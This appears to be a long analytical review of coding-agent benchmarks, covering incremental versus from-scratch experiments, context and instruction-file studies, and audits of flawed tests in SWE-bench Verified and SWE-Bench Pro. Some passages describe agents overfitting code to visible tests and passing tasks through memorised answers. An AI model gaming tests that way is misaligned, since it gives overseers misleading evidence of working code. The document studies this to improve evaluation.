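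Code Qwen's results suggest that an agent may sometimes score well without writing any code. In three clean-state runs with the minimal prompt, it read some files and stopped without writing any. Its score of 33.3% on Train-Ticket is consistent with two services scoring zero and one scoring 100%, which would account for two of those runs. But it scored at least 96.3% on each of the other projects, so no service there can have scored zero if services count equally. At least one of the three runs may therefore have received credit for a service that didn't exist. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't give scores for individual services, but a stub would have exposed this kind of error.

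### What the incremental scores measured

The agents could read the incremental tests and adjust their code to match, which should have raised their scores. With hidden tests, those scores would probably have been lower and the gap between the settings wider.

Given that advantage, an average of 60% is surprisingly low. Some of the shortfall probably comes from services that really didn't work, like the one without its MongoDB converters. Some may also come from structural problems, such as a missing class or a broken build. All the incremental scores on TeamSync are 0, 33.3 or 66.7%, which suggests that each of its three services passed either all its tests or none. When a whole suite fails at once, a structural problem is a more likely cause than a fault in the business logic.

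So the change of tests probably favoured the clean-state setting, while the visible tests favoured the incremental one. How far these effects offset each other is unknown. A measured score depends on how many services are correct and how often the tests misjudge them. Both could change with the setting, so the difference between 91 and 60 doesn't isolate the effect of surrounding code.

### Public and private projects

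The gap between the settings came mostly from the two private projects:

| | Incremental | Clean state | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public projects (PiggyMetrics, Train-Ticket) | 75.8% | 89.6% | 13.8 points |
| Private projects (TeamSync, Project-Management) | 44.5% | 92.3% | 47.8 points |

These figures are averages over the three agents and both prompts. Agents did not do better without existing code in every case. With the minimal prompt, Codex did slightly better on Train-Ticket inside the existing system (100%) than from requirements (97.0%).

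Adnan and colleagues attribute the lower scores on private projects to contamination. PiggyMetrics and Train-Ticket were probably in the models' training data, and a student project is much less likely to have been. Contamination could well explain the incremental results, because an agent that has memorized the original code can also reproduce the names its unit tests require.

In the clean-state results, however, agents scored slightly higher on the private projects, although the paper says they consistently did worse on them. Contamination may still have helped on the public projects without affecting the score, since most clean-state scores were close to the maximum. But with only two projects of each kind, other differences are just as hard to rule out. The private projects may have had more fragile tests or less documentation, and the original Project-Management code failed some of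 its own unit tests.

### Which conclusions survive

Comparisons between agents within one setting are more reliable than the comparison between settings, because every agent faced the same tests. With the minimal prompt, Claude Code and Codex outperformed Code Qwen in the incremental setting by more than 20 points on average. The size of that lead is uncertain because each agent attempted each service only once.

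In the study, Codex also rebuilt three Train-Ticket services inside the existing system and passed all of their original unit tests, which required working code that fitted the existing structure. The result is weaker evidence of how agents would perform on unfamiliar software, because Codex could see the tests and may have remembered the original code.

A summary of the old implementation does not reliably help agents. On Train-Ticket, scores in the incremental setting were much lower with a summary, but Code Qwen scored much higher with one in the clean state, where it had previously failed to write some of the code. It is unclear whether summaries lower scores in general.

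The study does not establish that agents produce functionally correct services 95% of the time from requirements alone. The figure is the share of tests passed, the tests may not have exercised the generated code, and half of the clean-state runs included a summary of the original. The study also does not establish that surrounding code makes agents worse. The paper's more defensible conclusion is that the evaluation method and the available context both strongly affect how capable an agent appears.

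No independent replication has settled the question. Adnan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) included the same 12 services in *ArchBench*, a public benchmark for software architecture, but at publication its leaderboard showed the original study's results for this task, and the automated grading was not yet ready. The original researchers published all 144 generated services and the prompts, so others could run a common set of tests on both groups without generating new code.

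## Experiments that change the available context under comparable tests

The microservice experiment changed the tests along with the setting, so it couldn't show how much the surrounding code mattered. Other experiments from 2025 and 2026 isolate that effect better by changing what an agent can see, or what its code must conform to, while grading each version with the same tests or at least the same kind of test. In these experiments, removing the rest of a repository had no consistent effect on scores. Describing the expected behaviour more fully and showing agents the tests both seem to have mattered much more. Requiring a particular internal structure lowered scores, even though the tests checked only outward behaviour.

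### Features built inside a repository and from scratch

Zhou and colleagues drew FeatureBench's 200 tasks from 24 Python projects, including pandas and scikit-learn. Their software traces a project's tests to find and remove the functions that make up a feature. A language model chooses the starting points by reading the test file and separating the functions that the tests target from those that only help to run them. Its classifications matched experts' labels for 92% of 605 imports. The software then follows calls outward from the target functions and stops when none of the feature's functions are left or when it has removed a set number of lines, between 3,000 and 5,000.

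At level 1 (L1), the agent works in the repository with the feature removed. At level 2 (L2), the agent writes the feature as a separate package without the repository. The prompt gives the import paths and function signatures at both levels, so the comparison measures what the rest of the repository adds once the agent knows the interface. At L1, the original human code averages 790 lines in about 16 files, compared with 33 lines in fewer than two files for a SWE-bench fix.

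Zhou and colleagues tested seven combinations of harness and model:

| Harness and model | Resolved, L1 | Resolved, L2 | Tests passed, L1 | Tests passed, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 3.6% | 2.9% | 22.4% | 35.2% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.8% | 5.9% | 20.8% | 32.6% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3 Pro | 4.2% | 5.9% | 29.0% | 35.6% |
| Gemini-CLI, Gemini 3 Pro | 4.8% | 5.9% | 32.1% | 34.0% |
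| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.4% | 5.9% | 46.2% | 42.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.4% | 8.8% | 43.6% | 41.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex | 13.9% | 5.9% | 43.0% | 35.2% |
| **Average** | **7.7%** | **5.9%** | **33.9%** | **36.7%** |

The resolved rate was lower from scratch in only four of the seven combinations and higher in the other three. The pass rate was higher from scratch in four of the seven. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that building from scratch is substantially harder, citing the lower resolved rates.

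The L2 percentages also come from very few tasks. They are all multiples of 1/34, which implies 34 tasks at L2 and 166 at L1. Weighting the two levels by those counts reproduces the paper's overall scores on both measures for six of the seven combinations. The exception is DeepSeek, where, for example, the weighted pass rate is 22.8% but the paper reports 26.3%, so at least one of the DeepSeek figures is probably wrong.

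GPT-5.1-Codex's rates of 13.9% and 5.9% therefore mean that it resolved 23 of 166 tasks at one level and 2 of 34 at the other. If the two levels were equally hard for it, a gap at least this extreme would still occur about 26% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The other gaps in resolved rates are smaller, and none of them is distinguishable from chance either. The pass rates are harder to test without a score for each task. If scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of about 35 points, which is plausible on a scale from 0 to 100, chance could easily produce gaps of up to 13 points. The largest gap, for Qwen3-Coder, is 12.8 points. *CodeSpec* (2026), a later study that compares agent designs on FeatureBench, estimates this uncertainty by resampling the task results 10,000 times and reporting the spread.

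A bigger problem is that the two levels mostly contain different features. One feature, a layer-normalisation routine from Liger-Kernel, appears in the paper at both levels, but at least 132 of the 166 L1 tasks can't have a counterpart among the 34 L2 tasks. Zhou and colleagues write that they held everything constant except the code context, but that can only be true of features that appear at both levels. If the L2 features happened to be smaller or better known, agents could pass more of their tests from scratch even though the missing repository made the work harder.

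Grading also differs slightly. An agent working inside the repository can break existing features and fail the regression tests. This probably can't happen to an agent working from scratch, because the grader restores the original repository before running the tests. That should raise resolved rates at L2.

FeatureBench doesn't show a clear effect of surrounding code in either direction. Its results do suggest that a 30-point advantage for starting from scratch, like the one in the microservice study, is unlikely to hold in general. All of these scores date from February 2026, and developers have released stronger models since, so the absolute numbers are a poor guide to what agents can build now.

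### Hidden names, visible tests and fuller descriptions

Zhou and colleagues also ran two experiments in which the tasks stayed the same, using a random sample of 30.

The first experiment removed the function signatures and import paths from the prompts. GPT-5.1-Codex went from six resolved tasks to five, and Gemini 3 Pro went from three to one. The paper describes this as a marked decline, but a difference of one or two tasks is weak evidence. GPT-5.1-Codex's score also changed by one task when an engineer revised the wording of the same 30 prompts. The more interesting result is that GPT-5.1-Codex still resolved five tasks without the interface. The tests call functions by name, so it must have found the right names elsewhere, perhaps in the rest of the prompt, the repository or its training data.

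In the second experiment, the agents could read the tests. Gemini 3 Pro then resolved 18 of the 30 tasks (60%) and GPT-5.1-Codex resolved 19 (63%). This gain is far too large to be due to chance. The prompts already gave the names, so most of the gain must come from something else in the tests. The tests show exactly which results are required to pass, and an agent can run them repeatedly until its code does. An agent can also fit its code to the tested cases and neglect others, so some of the extra passes may be programs that a user would find broken.

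This result suggests that the visible tests in the microservice study may have raised its incremental scores a good deal. It also makes scores from different benchmarks hard to compare. In *RACE-Bench*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 528 requests for new features, along with the tests that had to start passing. Three agents, all running a DeepSeek model, resolved between 29% and 70% of the requests. Those rates are more comparable to FeatureBench's visible-test condition than to its much lower main results.

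A larger experiment changed the task description and left both the repository and the tests alone. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, collected 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. They wrote up to three texts for each one. The problem statement resembles a normal GitHub issue. A list of requirements adds details that the tests check. Where a task needs new functions or classes, an interface section gives the names and signatures that the tests use. Deng and colleagues then compared agents that had all of this with agents that had only the problem statement:

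| Model | Full description | Problem statement only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.9% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 8.2% |

Both models resolved about two thirds fewer tasks. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests rejecting valid solutions, because agents with less guidance write more varied code and the tests accept only a narrow range. If the agents' code was equally good in both conditions, the tests rejected about two thirds of the solutions that would otherwise have counted as correct.

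That is probably too high, because the extra text contains more than names. In one task from Open Library, a website that catalogues books, the problem statement asks for Google Books as a fallback source when Amazon has no data on a book. The requirements add that the new function must be called `stage_from_google_books` and that the fallback should run only when a request sets two particular options to true. The function name looks arbitrary from the issue, but the condition isn't, because ignoring it changes how the program behaves for users. An agent with only the problem statement could get either one wrong. The experiment removed both kinds of detail together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

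Still, the agents had the complete repository in both conditions, and it didn't make up for the missing text. Existing code can show how a project usually does things, but often not what the developers had decided about a feature that didn't exist yet. Comparing this result with FeatureBench's weakly suggests that the missing descriptions of behaviour mattered more than the missing names. FeatureBench's agents solved only one or two fewer tasks out of 30 when just the interface was hidden, although FeatureBench used different tasks and models.

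The size of agents' patches offers some indirect evidence on this. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) compares one agent's successful patches with the human originals on several benchmarks. On FeatBench (a different benchmark from FeatureBench), which gives no implementation hints, the agent's patches touched more files, lines and functions than the human ones. On FEA-Bench, which supplies signatures and short descriptions of the functions, they were about the same size. Hints may therefore steer an agent towards the reference solution, but this evidence is only suggestive because the benchmarks also use different projects and tasks, and no task was tested both with and without hints.

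### Required structure

An agent adding to an existing system usually has to fit its code into an architecture and a database that other people chose, while an agent starting in an empty directory can often choose whatever is easiest. In *Constraint Decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) measured how much this freedom helps.

They had agents build the same web server again and again from an empty directory. The server runs Conduit, a simple publishing site that developers often build as a demonstration. A specification of about 500 lines fixes the API, which consists of 19 operations on articles, comments, users, profiles and tags. Each task names one of eight web frameworks, the libraries that handle incoming requests. Beyond that, the prompt adds between zero and three structural requirements:

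- an architecture, with the code split into four layers in separate folders, where each layer depends only on the one below
- a database, either PostgreSQL or SQLite
- an object-relational mapper, which is a library that translates between a program's objects and the rows of a database

Pairing the frameworks with the valid combinations of requirements gives 80 tasks, and the agents attempted each task three times. All versions are checked with the same behavioural tests, which send 32 web requests to the running server and make 291 checks on the replies.

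The table shows the average percentage of checks passed, by number of structural requirements. It includes the eight combinations that passed more than half of the checks when there were no structural requirements.

| Harness and model | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5-mini | 51.7 | 46.8 | 27.1 | 23.7 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5-mini | 65.8 | 63.2 | 56.7 | 52.2 |
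| mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 86.4 | 66.4 | 52.6 | 46.1 |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 73.0 | 51.7 | 42.7 | 27.6 |
| mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax-M2.5* | 88.6 | 92.5 | 66.8 | 58.3 |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5* | 95.6 | 97.0 | 87.3 | 78.6 |
| mini-SWE-agent, Kimi-K2.5* | 85.4 | 70.9 | 62.9 | 53.7 |
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.2* | 78.2 | 49.3 | 27.1 | 48.0 |

*These models attempted a subset of 16 tasks, four for each number of requirements.

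The average drop from no requirements to three is 30 points. The share of runs that passed everything fell further, from about 51% to 17%. But MiniMax-M2.5 did slightly better with one requirement than with none, and GPT-5.2 recovered when the third was added, perhaps because naming the mapper made the intended design clearer. Each GPT-5.2 figure comes from only 12 runs, though, so the changes between them may not mean much.

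Overspecified tests can't explain this decline. The tests never refer to a class, a file or a database table, so a server can't fail them because the agent chose unexpected names. Fewer passing tests therefore mean that the server works less well. A separate program searches the code for signs of the required structure, and Dente and colleagues gave a run zero if it didn't follow that structure, but removing this penalty raises no score by more than 2.7 points. In their analysis of failed runs by Qwen3-Coder-Next, only 1% failed mainly because they violated a requirement. About 71% had logic errors, meaning the server started and accepted requests but gave wrong replies.

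Some of the 30 points reflect extra work rather than the difficulty of conforming. Dente and colleagues estimated the effect of each requirement by comparing pairs of tasks that differ only in that requirement. Requiring PostgreSQL lowered scores by 19 points, and requiring SQLite lowered them by 14. With no such requirement, an agent can presumably keep the data in memory, so a database gives it more to build and more that can go wrong. Faulty queries and database errors accounted for nearly half of Qwen3-Coder-Next's logic errors. Requiring the mapper lowered scores by 1.5 points or less, which is within the margin of error.

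The layered architecture is the purest case, since it changes nothing a user of the server could notice. It lowered scores by 9 points, with a standard error of 1.6. This is good evidence that fitting code into a prescribed structure is difficult in itself, at least for these models.

Unwritten conventions also seem to matter. Across the three models that ran every task, servers built with Express, Koa and Flask, which leave most choices explicit, passed about half of the checks. Servers built with Django and FastAPI, which do more implicitly, passed about a quarter. How often each framework appears in the training data could also affect the results, although Django and FastAPI are both well known.

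The study covers one small application, and the models had probably seen its specification in training. Dente and colleagues chose this application partly for that reason, so that the basic task would be easy and the effect of the added structure would be easier to see. The effect could be larger or smaller in a different application, and newer models may handle the extra structure better.

### The same tests with existing code

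Dente and colleagues also ran 20 tasks in existing repositories. They took five public implementations of the Conduit server, removed one or more features from each (between 161 and 2,604 lines) and asked agents to restore them. All five repositories have a layered architecture, PostgreSQL and an object-relational mapper. The tests were the same ones as before. Dente and colleagues included these tasks mainly to check that agents also struggle outside an empty directory, but the results can be set beside the from-scratch results for seven combinations. The figures are the percentage of runs that fully succeeded:

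| Harness and model | From scratch, no structural requirements | From scratch, three requirements | Existing repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5-mini | 25.0 | 4.2 | 15.0 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5-mini | 62.5 | 33.3 | 48.3 |
| mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 45.8 | 6.2 | 16.7 |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 45.8 | 4.2 | 13.3 |
| mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax-M2.5 | 58.3 | 25.0 | 46.7 |
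| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.7 | 8.3 | 38.3 |
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.2 | 58.3 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| **Average** | **48.2** | **15.2** | **32.6** |

In every row, agents scored highest when they built from scratch with complete freedom, lower when they worked in an existing repository, and lowest when they built from scratch but had to produce a similar structure themselves. So whether existing code appears to help or hurt depends on which from-scratch task we compare it with.

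The version with three requirements is the fairer comparison, because the existing repositories have those same features. In that comparison, existing code is associated with a gain of about 17 points. The gain shouldn't all be credited to useful context, because an agent in a repository also has less to write when the remaining features already pass their tests. The frameworks and mappers aren't fully matched either, and GPT-5.2 made only one attempt at each repository task. Still, the difference is in the opposite direction from the one in the microservice study, and here the tests were identical and didn't depend on internal names.

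### Whether agents find and use the relevant code

Existing code can help an agent only if the agent opens the right parts. *ContextBench* (2026) measures whether agents do this on 1,136 tasks from 66 repositories in eight languages. For each task, experienced developers started from the human fix, traced the functions, classes and variables it depends on, and marked the code needed to write it. The researchers checked most selections by giving GPT-5 only the marked code and seeing whether at least one of several attempts passed the tests. They then recorded what code agents looked at while solving the tasks, and had each agent list the code it considered essential before submitting its solution.

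The table gives results for four models in mini-SWE-agent on a subset of 500 tasks. Recall is the share of the marked lines that the agent collected, and precision is the share of its collected lines that were marked. Usage drop reflects how much of the code the agent retrieved was missing from what it finally used.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Usage drop | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
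| GPT-5 | 60.6% | 30.1% | 17.9% | 47.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.8% | 37.4% | 19.6% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.3% | 52.9% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Devstral 2 | 40.4% | 48.5% | 43.5% | 40.2% |

Even the best of these models missed about 40% of the relevant lines, and most of what GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 collected was irrelevant by the developers' standard. The models are from 2025 and the researchers chose hard tasks, so current agents probably do better on ordinary work.

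The markings don't seem to depend much on which solution the developers started from. In 82 tasks that had two different working patches, the code that each patch required overlapped by 95% on average.

The two models with higher recall also resolved more tasks. This fits the idea that finding the right code leads to success, but with four models, it could easily be that stronger models are better at both. GPT-5 found slightly more of the marked code than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but resolved fewer tasks. Prometheus, a harness that searches a graph of the repository, resolved the most tasks of the five harnesses tested with GPT-5 (51.2%) but had the lowest precision for individual lines. The usage figures also need some caution because they rely partly on agents' own declarations, and an agent may use code without listing it.

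Failures on other benchmarks suggest that agents often don't read enough. Zhou and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5's most common error in its failures on FeatureBench was a reference to a name that Python couldn't find. The agent also often guessed what a component in another file looked like instead of opening the file. In *RACE-Bench*, Liu and colleagues compared agents' plans with reference steps from patches that developers had accepted. Agents usually understood a feature's purpose, but their plans matched the reference less well as they became more concrete, from choosing files to listing the necessary steps. Some of the mismatch may be harmless, since the accepted patch is only one way to add a feature. However, patches that failed the tests covered 36% less of the reference than patches that passed, so not all departures from it were valid alternatives.

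Selecting context for the agent can help if the selection is good. *SWE Context Bench* (2026) tests whether agents benefit from material about earlier, related tasks. Agents resolved the most tasks when the researchers supplied a short summary of the correct earlier task. When agents had to retrieve the material themselves, the gains were small, and irrelevant material sometimes lowered their scores. Summaries of the old implementation coincided with lower scores in parts of the microservice experiment, but the *SWE Context Bench* result suggests that summaries are not harmful in themselves.

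Research on this question is older than coding agents. As Khatri recounts, benchmarks and methods from 2023 and 2024 such as RepoCoder, CrossCodeEval and RepoBench studied how to retrieve code from elsewhere in a repository before a model wrote its answer. In such systems, the software around the model did the searching, so the results are weak evidence about current agents, which can search, run the code and search again.

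### Repository instruction files

It's easy to add or remove an instruction file such as AGENTS.md without changing anything else, so experiments on these files are among the cleanest tests of added context.

Gloaguen and colleagues used 300 tasks from SWE-bench, whose repositories have no such files, and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects that have them. They ran four agents on each task without a file and with one generated by a language model. On the new tasks, they also tried the developers' own file. Each task had the same tests in every condition. A language model wrote the tests for the new tasks, and the researchers reviewed them and corrected those that were too close to the reference solution.

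The developers' files raised the resolved rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points compared with having no file, but the difference isn't significant (p = 0.21). They did better than the generated files (p = 0.038), though this result is only suggestive because it is one of several comparisons and each agent attempted each task only once.

The instruction files probably brought no clear benefit because they mostly contained information agents could have found anyway. Most of the generated files included an overview of the repository, but agents with an instruction file took about as many steps to reach the first relevant file as agents without one. One model, GPT-5.1 mini, took longer, partly because it searched for the instruction file and read it again when its contents were already in the prompt. All the tasks were in Python, which models know well, so a good overview might help more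 in a less common language.

It is less certain that these files always make agents more expensive. In the experiments by Gloaguen and colleagues, costs rose because agents ran more tests and read more files. But Khatri mentions another 2026 study that found savings in time and tokens for Codex-family agents. How the file reaches the agent may also matter. Khatri's own experiment compared putting the whole file in the prompt with giving the agent a hint about where to look things up. For most of the repositories, though, the hint led to a broader set of pages than the file, so the comparison also changed the content.

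Instruction files can still be useful for conventions that an agent wouldn't guess. Agents used uv, a Python package manager, an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when none did. A maintainer might care a good deal about that difference, but a patch gets the same score whichever tool the agent used.

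## Audits of benchmark tests

Unlike experiments that change what an agent can see, audits leave the task unchanged and check whether the grading was right. Most cover benchmarks that give the agent the whole repository, so the grading errors they find can't be caused by starting from an empty directory. By the broadest estimate, about a quarter of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and a third of those in SWE-Bench Pro have tests that can reject valid work. The tests also accept a good deal of wrong work, so grading errors can raise published scores as well as lower them.

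### SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team checked every problem the engineers reported.

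The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced implementation details that the task didn't state (OpenAI called these narrow tests). In 18.8%, they checked for functionality that the task didn't ask for (wide tests). Another 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The pylint task's tests are narrow because they import `get_annotation`, a function the issue doesn't mention. The issue includes a short example class and the text the user wants to see in the diagram, `a : String`, so a test could have run the diagram tool on that class and looked for the text.

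A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, is an example of the wide kind. A developer had fixed three separate issues with the function `nthroot_mod` in one pull request, and the tests cover all three. The task description includes only one, about a missing root at zero. Models often fixed that problem correctly but failed the tests because their code lacked the other two fixes, which they had not been asked to make. *Relic* (2026) states the principle that "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be". If a specification requires JSON and CSV support, a test can fairly use an unseen JSON file but not a YAML file.

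OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model struggled with, and flawed tests are one reason models struggle, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. The true share is probably higher than 16.4%, since the other 362 tasks may include flawed tests that o3 happened to pass.

If all 82 tasks had been impossible, no agent could have scored above 83.6%. Yet Dang and colleagues later recorded a score of about 94% on tasks adapted from the same set. Unless the adaptation changed many tests, the best agents now pass many of the tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered flawed.

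### Memory in place of missing information

A model can pass an unfair test if it saw the answer in training. OpenAI began to suspect this had happened when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's researchers had judged almost impossible. One was the Django task whose tests require the parameter `edit_only`, which GPT-5.2 recalled from training. GPT-5.2 also reasoned that the repository might predate the parameter and predicted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

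To look for memorised tasks more widely, the researchers had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in the set. GPT-5 had the fix and the tests, and could try different approaches over 15 turns to draw out details. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the fix, including a new pattern for valid usernames. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change to the astronomy library Astropy and quoted the comment next to it. Another model checked whether GPT-5 had revealed too much in the strongest examples.

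This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it does not show how much their scores depended on it. OpenAI does not report what share of the tasks each model could recall, and a model that produces a fix when questioned may not use it in an ordinary run. The `edit_only` case is stronger evidence that recall can affect scores, because the recall happened while the model was solving the task.

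Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that AI companies now acknowledge memorisation in the small print of their launches. OpenAI attached a note about it to GPT-5.5's score on SWE-Bench Pro, and Anthropic mentioned suspected memorisation on the Verified, Pro and multilingual versions of SWE-Bench in its notes for Claude Opus 4.7.

### SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Deng and colleagues had added lists of requirements and interface details to the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, which should have prevented many unfair failures. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI published an audit of those tasks and withdrew its recommendation.

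An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and some models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI had these reviewed in two ways. In the first, Codex agents investigated each task inside its repository, where they could run the tests and study nearby code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the public set. OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%.

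Both reviews covered only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so they would have missed any flaw that the filter missed. The engineers might also have judged some sound tasks to be flawed, because they knew that the filter had flagged them. They formed their own view before reading the filter's analysis, which should have limited this effect.

"Broken" also covers problems other than tests that reject good code. Two of OpenAI's four categories match the narrow and wide tests it had found in Verified. The third is tests that check too little, so incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, against 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. The fourth is misleading instructions. In one task, the agent has to print a table of contents, and the instructions specify the exact spacing, with one space before the first vertical bar. The hidden tests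 require two spaces, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly fails.

A score of 80.3% means the top model resolved 587 tasks, but the engineers judged only 482 tasks sound. Even if the model solved all 482, it must also have passed at least 105 that the engineers considered broken. The agent-assisted review found fewer broken tasks, which lowers the minimum to 56. Some of these passes probably came from tests that check too little, and others from good guesses or memory. OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks, as Ganhotra complains, so outsiders can't tell which passes had which cause.

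*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a later repair of the benchmark, found much more to change. The team had a model compare each task's instructions with its tests and human fix, then ran four combinations of agent and model on every task and examined why each failure occurred. These checks flagged 200 tasks, but the team eventually repaired or removed 480 of the 731 (66%), leaving 642 in the benchmark. This figure is much higher than OpenAI's, probably because the team also counted lesser defects, such as instructions that give away part of the solution, which make a task easier but not unfair.

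### The Spec-Test Coverage Gap

Expert review is slow and expensive, and OpenAI's totals mix several kinds of defect. Aggarwal and Hu tried to detect one defect, overspecified tests, using only the text of each task. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the specification and the tests for the new behaviour. They then judge whether every reasonable correct fix would pass, on a scale from 1 to 4 that Aggarwal and Hu call the Spec-Test Coverage Gap:

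| Score | What the tests check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost exactly what the specification describes | The issue says that clearing a queue leaves items behind, and the test clears it and checks that it is empty |
| 2 | Also what a careful reader would infer | The issue says that 2.5 rounds the wrong way, and the test also tries −2.5 |
| 3 | Visible behaviour, but only one of several valid choices | The issue asks for a clear error message, and the test requires exact wording |
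| 4 | How the developer wrote the fix | The issue concerns saving a user, and the test calls a private helper directly |

A task's score depends only on its strictest check, so one arbitrary detail is enough for a 3 or 4. A task is flagged if both models give it at least a 3.

To validate the judges, Aggarwal and Hu assembled 344 tasks already known to be overspecified or sound. The overspecified tasks were 112 that OpenAI had left out of Verified, after all three annotators said the tests might reject valid solutions, and 75 from Pro whose narrow tests another team had repaired. The sound ones were 157 Verified tasks that all three annotators had approved and that at least 90% of top agents had solved with different patches. Aggarwal and Hu used 138 of the tasks to adjust the judges' instructions and the other 206 to measure accuracy. The two judges together flagged 89% of the overspecified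 tasks and 4% of the sound ones. Claude alone achieved the same two rates, while GPT alone flagged 18% of the sound tasks.

Across the full benchmarks, the judges flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 public Pro tasks (35%). Correcting for the measured error rates leaves the Verified figure at about 23%, because missed cases and false alarms roughly cancel. The Pro figure is less certain. The judges caught only 78% of the known cases in Pro, so the true share would be above 40% if false alarms were as rare as on Verified. Aggarwal and Hu could not measure the false alarm rate on Pro because they had no Pro tasks known to be sound. The validation tasks were clear cases, so the judges' accuracy on borderline ones is unknown.

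The 30 top-scoring submissions to the Verified leaderboard resolved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks tend to be harder, but the gap remains among tasks that annotators expected to take about the same time:

| Estimated time to fix | Share of tasks flagged | Resolved, flagged | Resolved, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 13% | 41% | 93% |
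| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 25% | 32% | 85% |
| Over 1 hour | 58% | 16% | 68% |

A task can be difficult in ways that a time estimate doesn't capture, so these figures alone don't prove that the failing patches were correct.

### Regrading rejected patches

Aggarwal and Hu therefore loosened the flagged tests and reran old patches against them. If a test had failed good code over an arbitrary detail, removing only that detail should let the code pass. They collected 2,186 patches for flagged tasks from the top 30 submissions. Each patch had failed the tests for the new behaviour but had not broken any regression test. They then had Claude Opus 5.5 edit the tests, giving it the specification, the human fix and the judges' comments, but none of the agents' patches.

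Edited tests were valid only if at least one test for the new behaviour still failed on the unrepaired code, the human fix passed every test, and the patches that had originally resolved the task still did. Claude produced valid edits for 93 of the 108 tasks with patches to regrade. It left the tests for the other 15 unchanged because it assessed them as matching the specification. Of the 2,186 patches, 1,331 (61%) now passed.

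In one of these tasks, users wanted Django's administration site to show stored JSON data as valid JSON, and the issue proposed calling a particular method. The hidden tests also check how the site displays a dictionary that can't be stored as JSON. Patches that followed the proposal crashed on that dictionary. After Claude removed the check, all 20 regraded patches passed.

Another task was based on a request for pylint to stop storing data in its own folder in the user's home directory and follow a standard that puts such data in `~/.local/share`. The original test accepts only the user's cache directory. None of the top 30 submissions had resolved the task under that test, but all 30 passed the looser one. The original test contradicts the most natural reading of the issue, so even a very careful developer would probably have failed it.

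*Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for less common programming languages, gives a smaller example of the same method. Its original tests for one task required a program to convert descriptions from one text format to another, which the problem statement didn't ask for. Three patches from Claude Opus 5.5 failed these tests, then passed after the benchmark's builders removed the extra requirement.

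### Whether relaxed tests admit wrong code

Loosening any test will let more patches pass, including wrong ones. To measure this effect, Aggarwal and Hu took 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged and told Claude to loosen one requirement. Of the 417 patches that had failed on those tasks, 120 (29%) then passed.

Most of the 120 patches came from five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu inspected a few patches from each and found that in four of the five tasks, the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related case that the deleted requirement had covered. So relaxed tests let some wrong code pass, at least when the deleted requirement was legitimate.

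Subtracting 29 from 61 does not give the share of correct patches, because the control differed from the flagged tasks. In the control, Claude had to remove a requirement it had been told was sound. On flagged tasks, it could remove only what the specification left open, and it could decline. This suggests that the control overstates the problem. However, Claude's edits to flagged tests were larger, with a median of 11 changed lines against 5 in the control, although larger edits did not lead to more patches passing. The rate was 77% for edits of up to 5 lines and 66% for those of 16 or more.

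A second control used the same instructions for both groups, without the judges' comments. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to change any of the 79 unflagged tasks, so no patch passed, while 49% passed on the flagged ones. The model was also one of the two judges, so this difference partly reflects its own opinion. A comparison limited to tasks that no top submission had originally resolved is better evidence because it accounts for difficulty. On those tasks, 545 of 745 regraded patches passed when the task was flagged, and none of 30 passed in the forced control.

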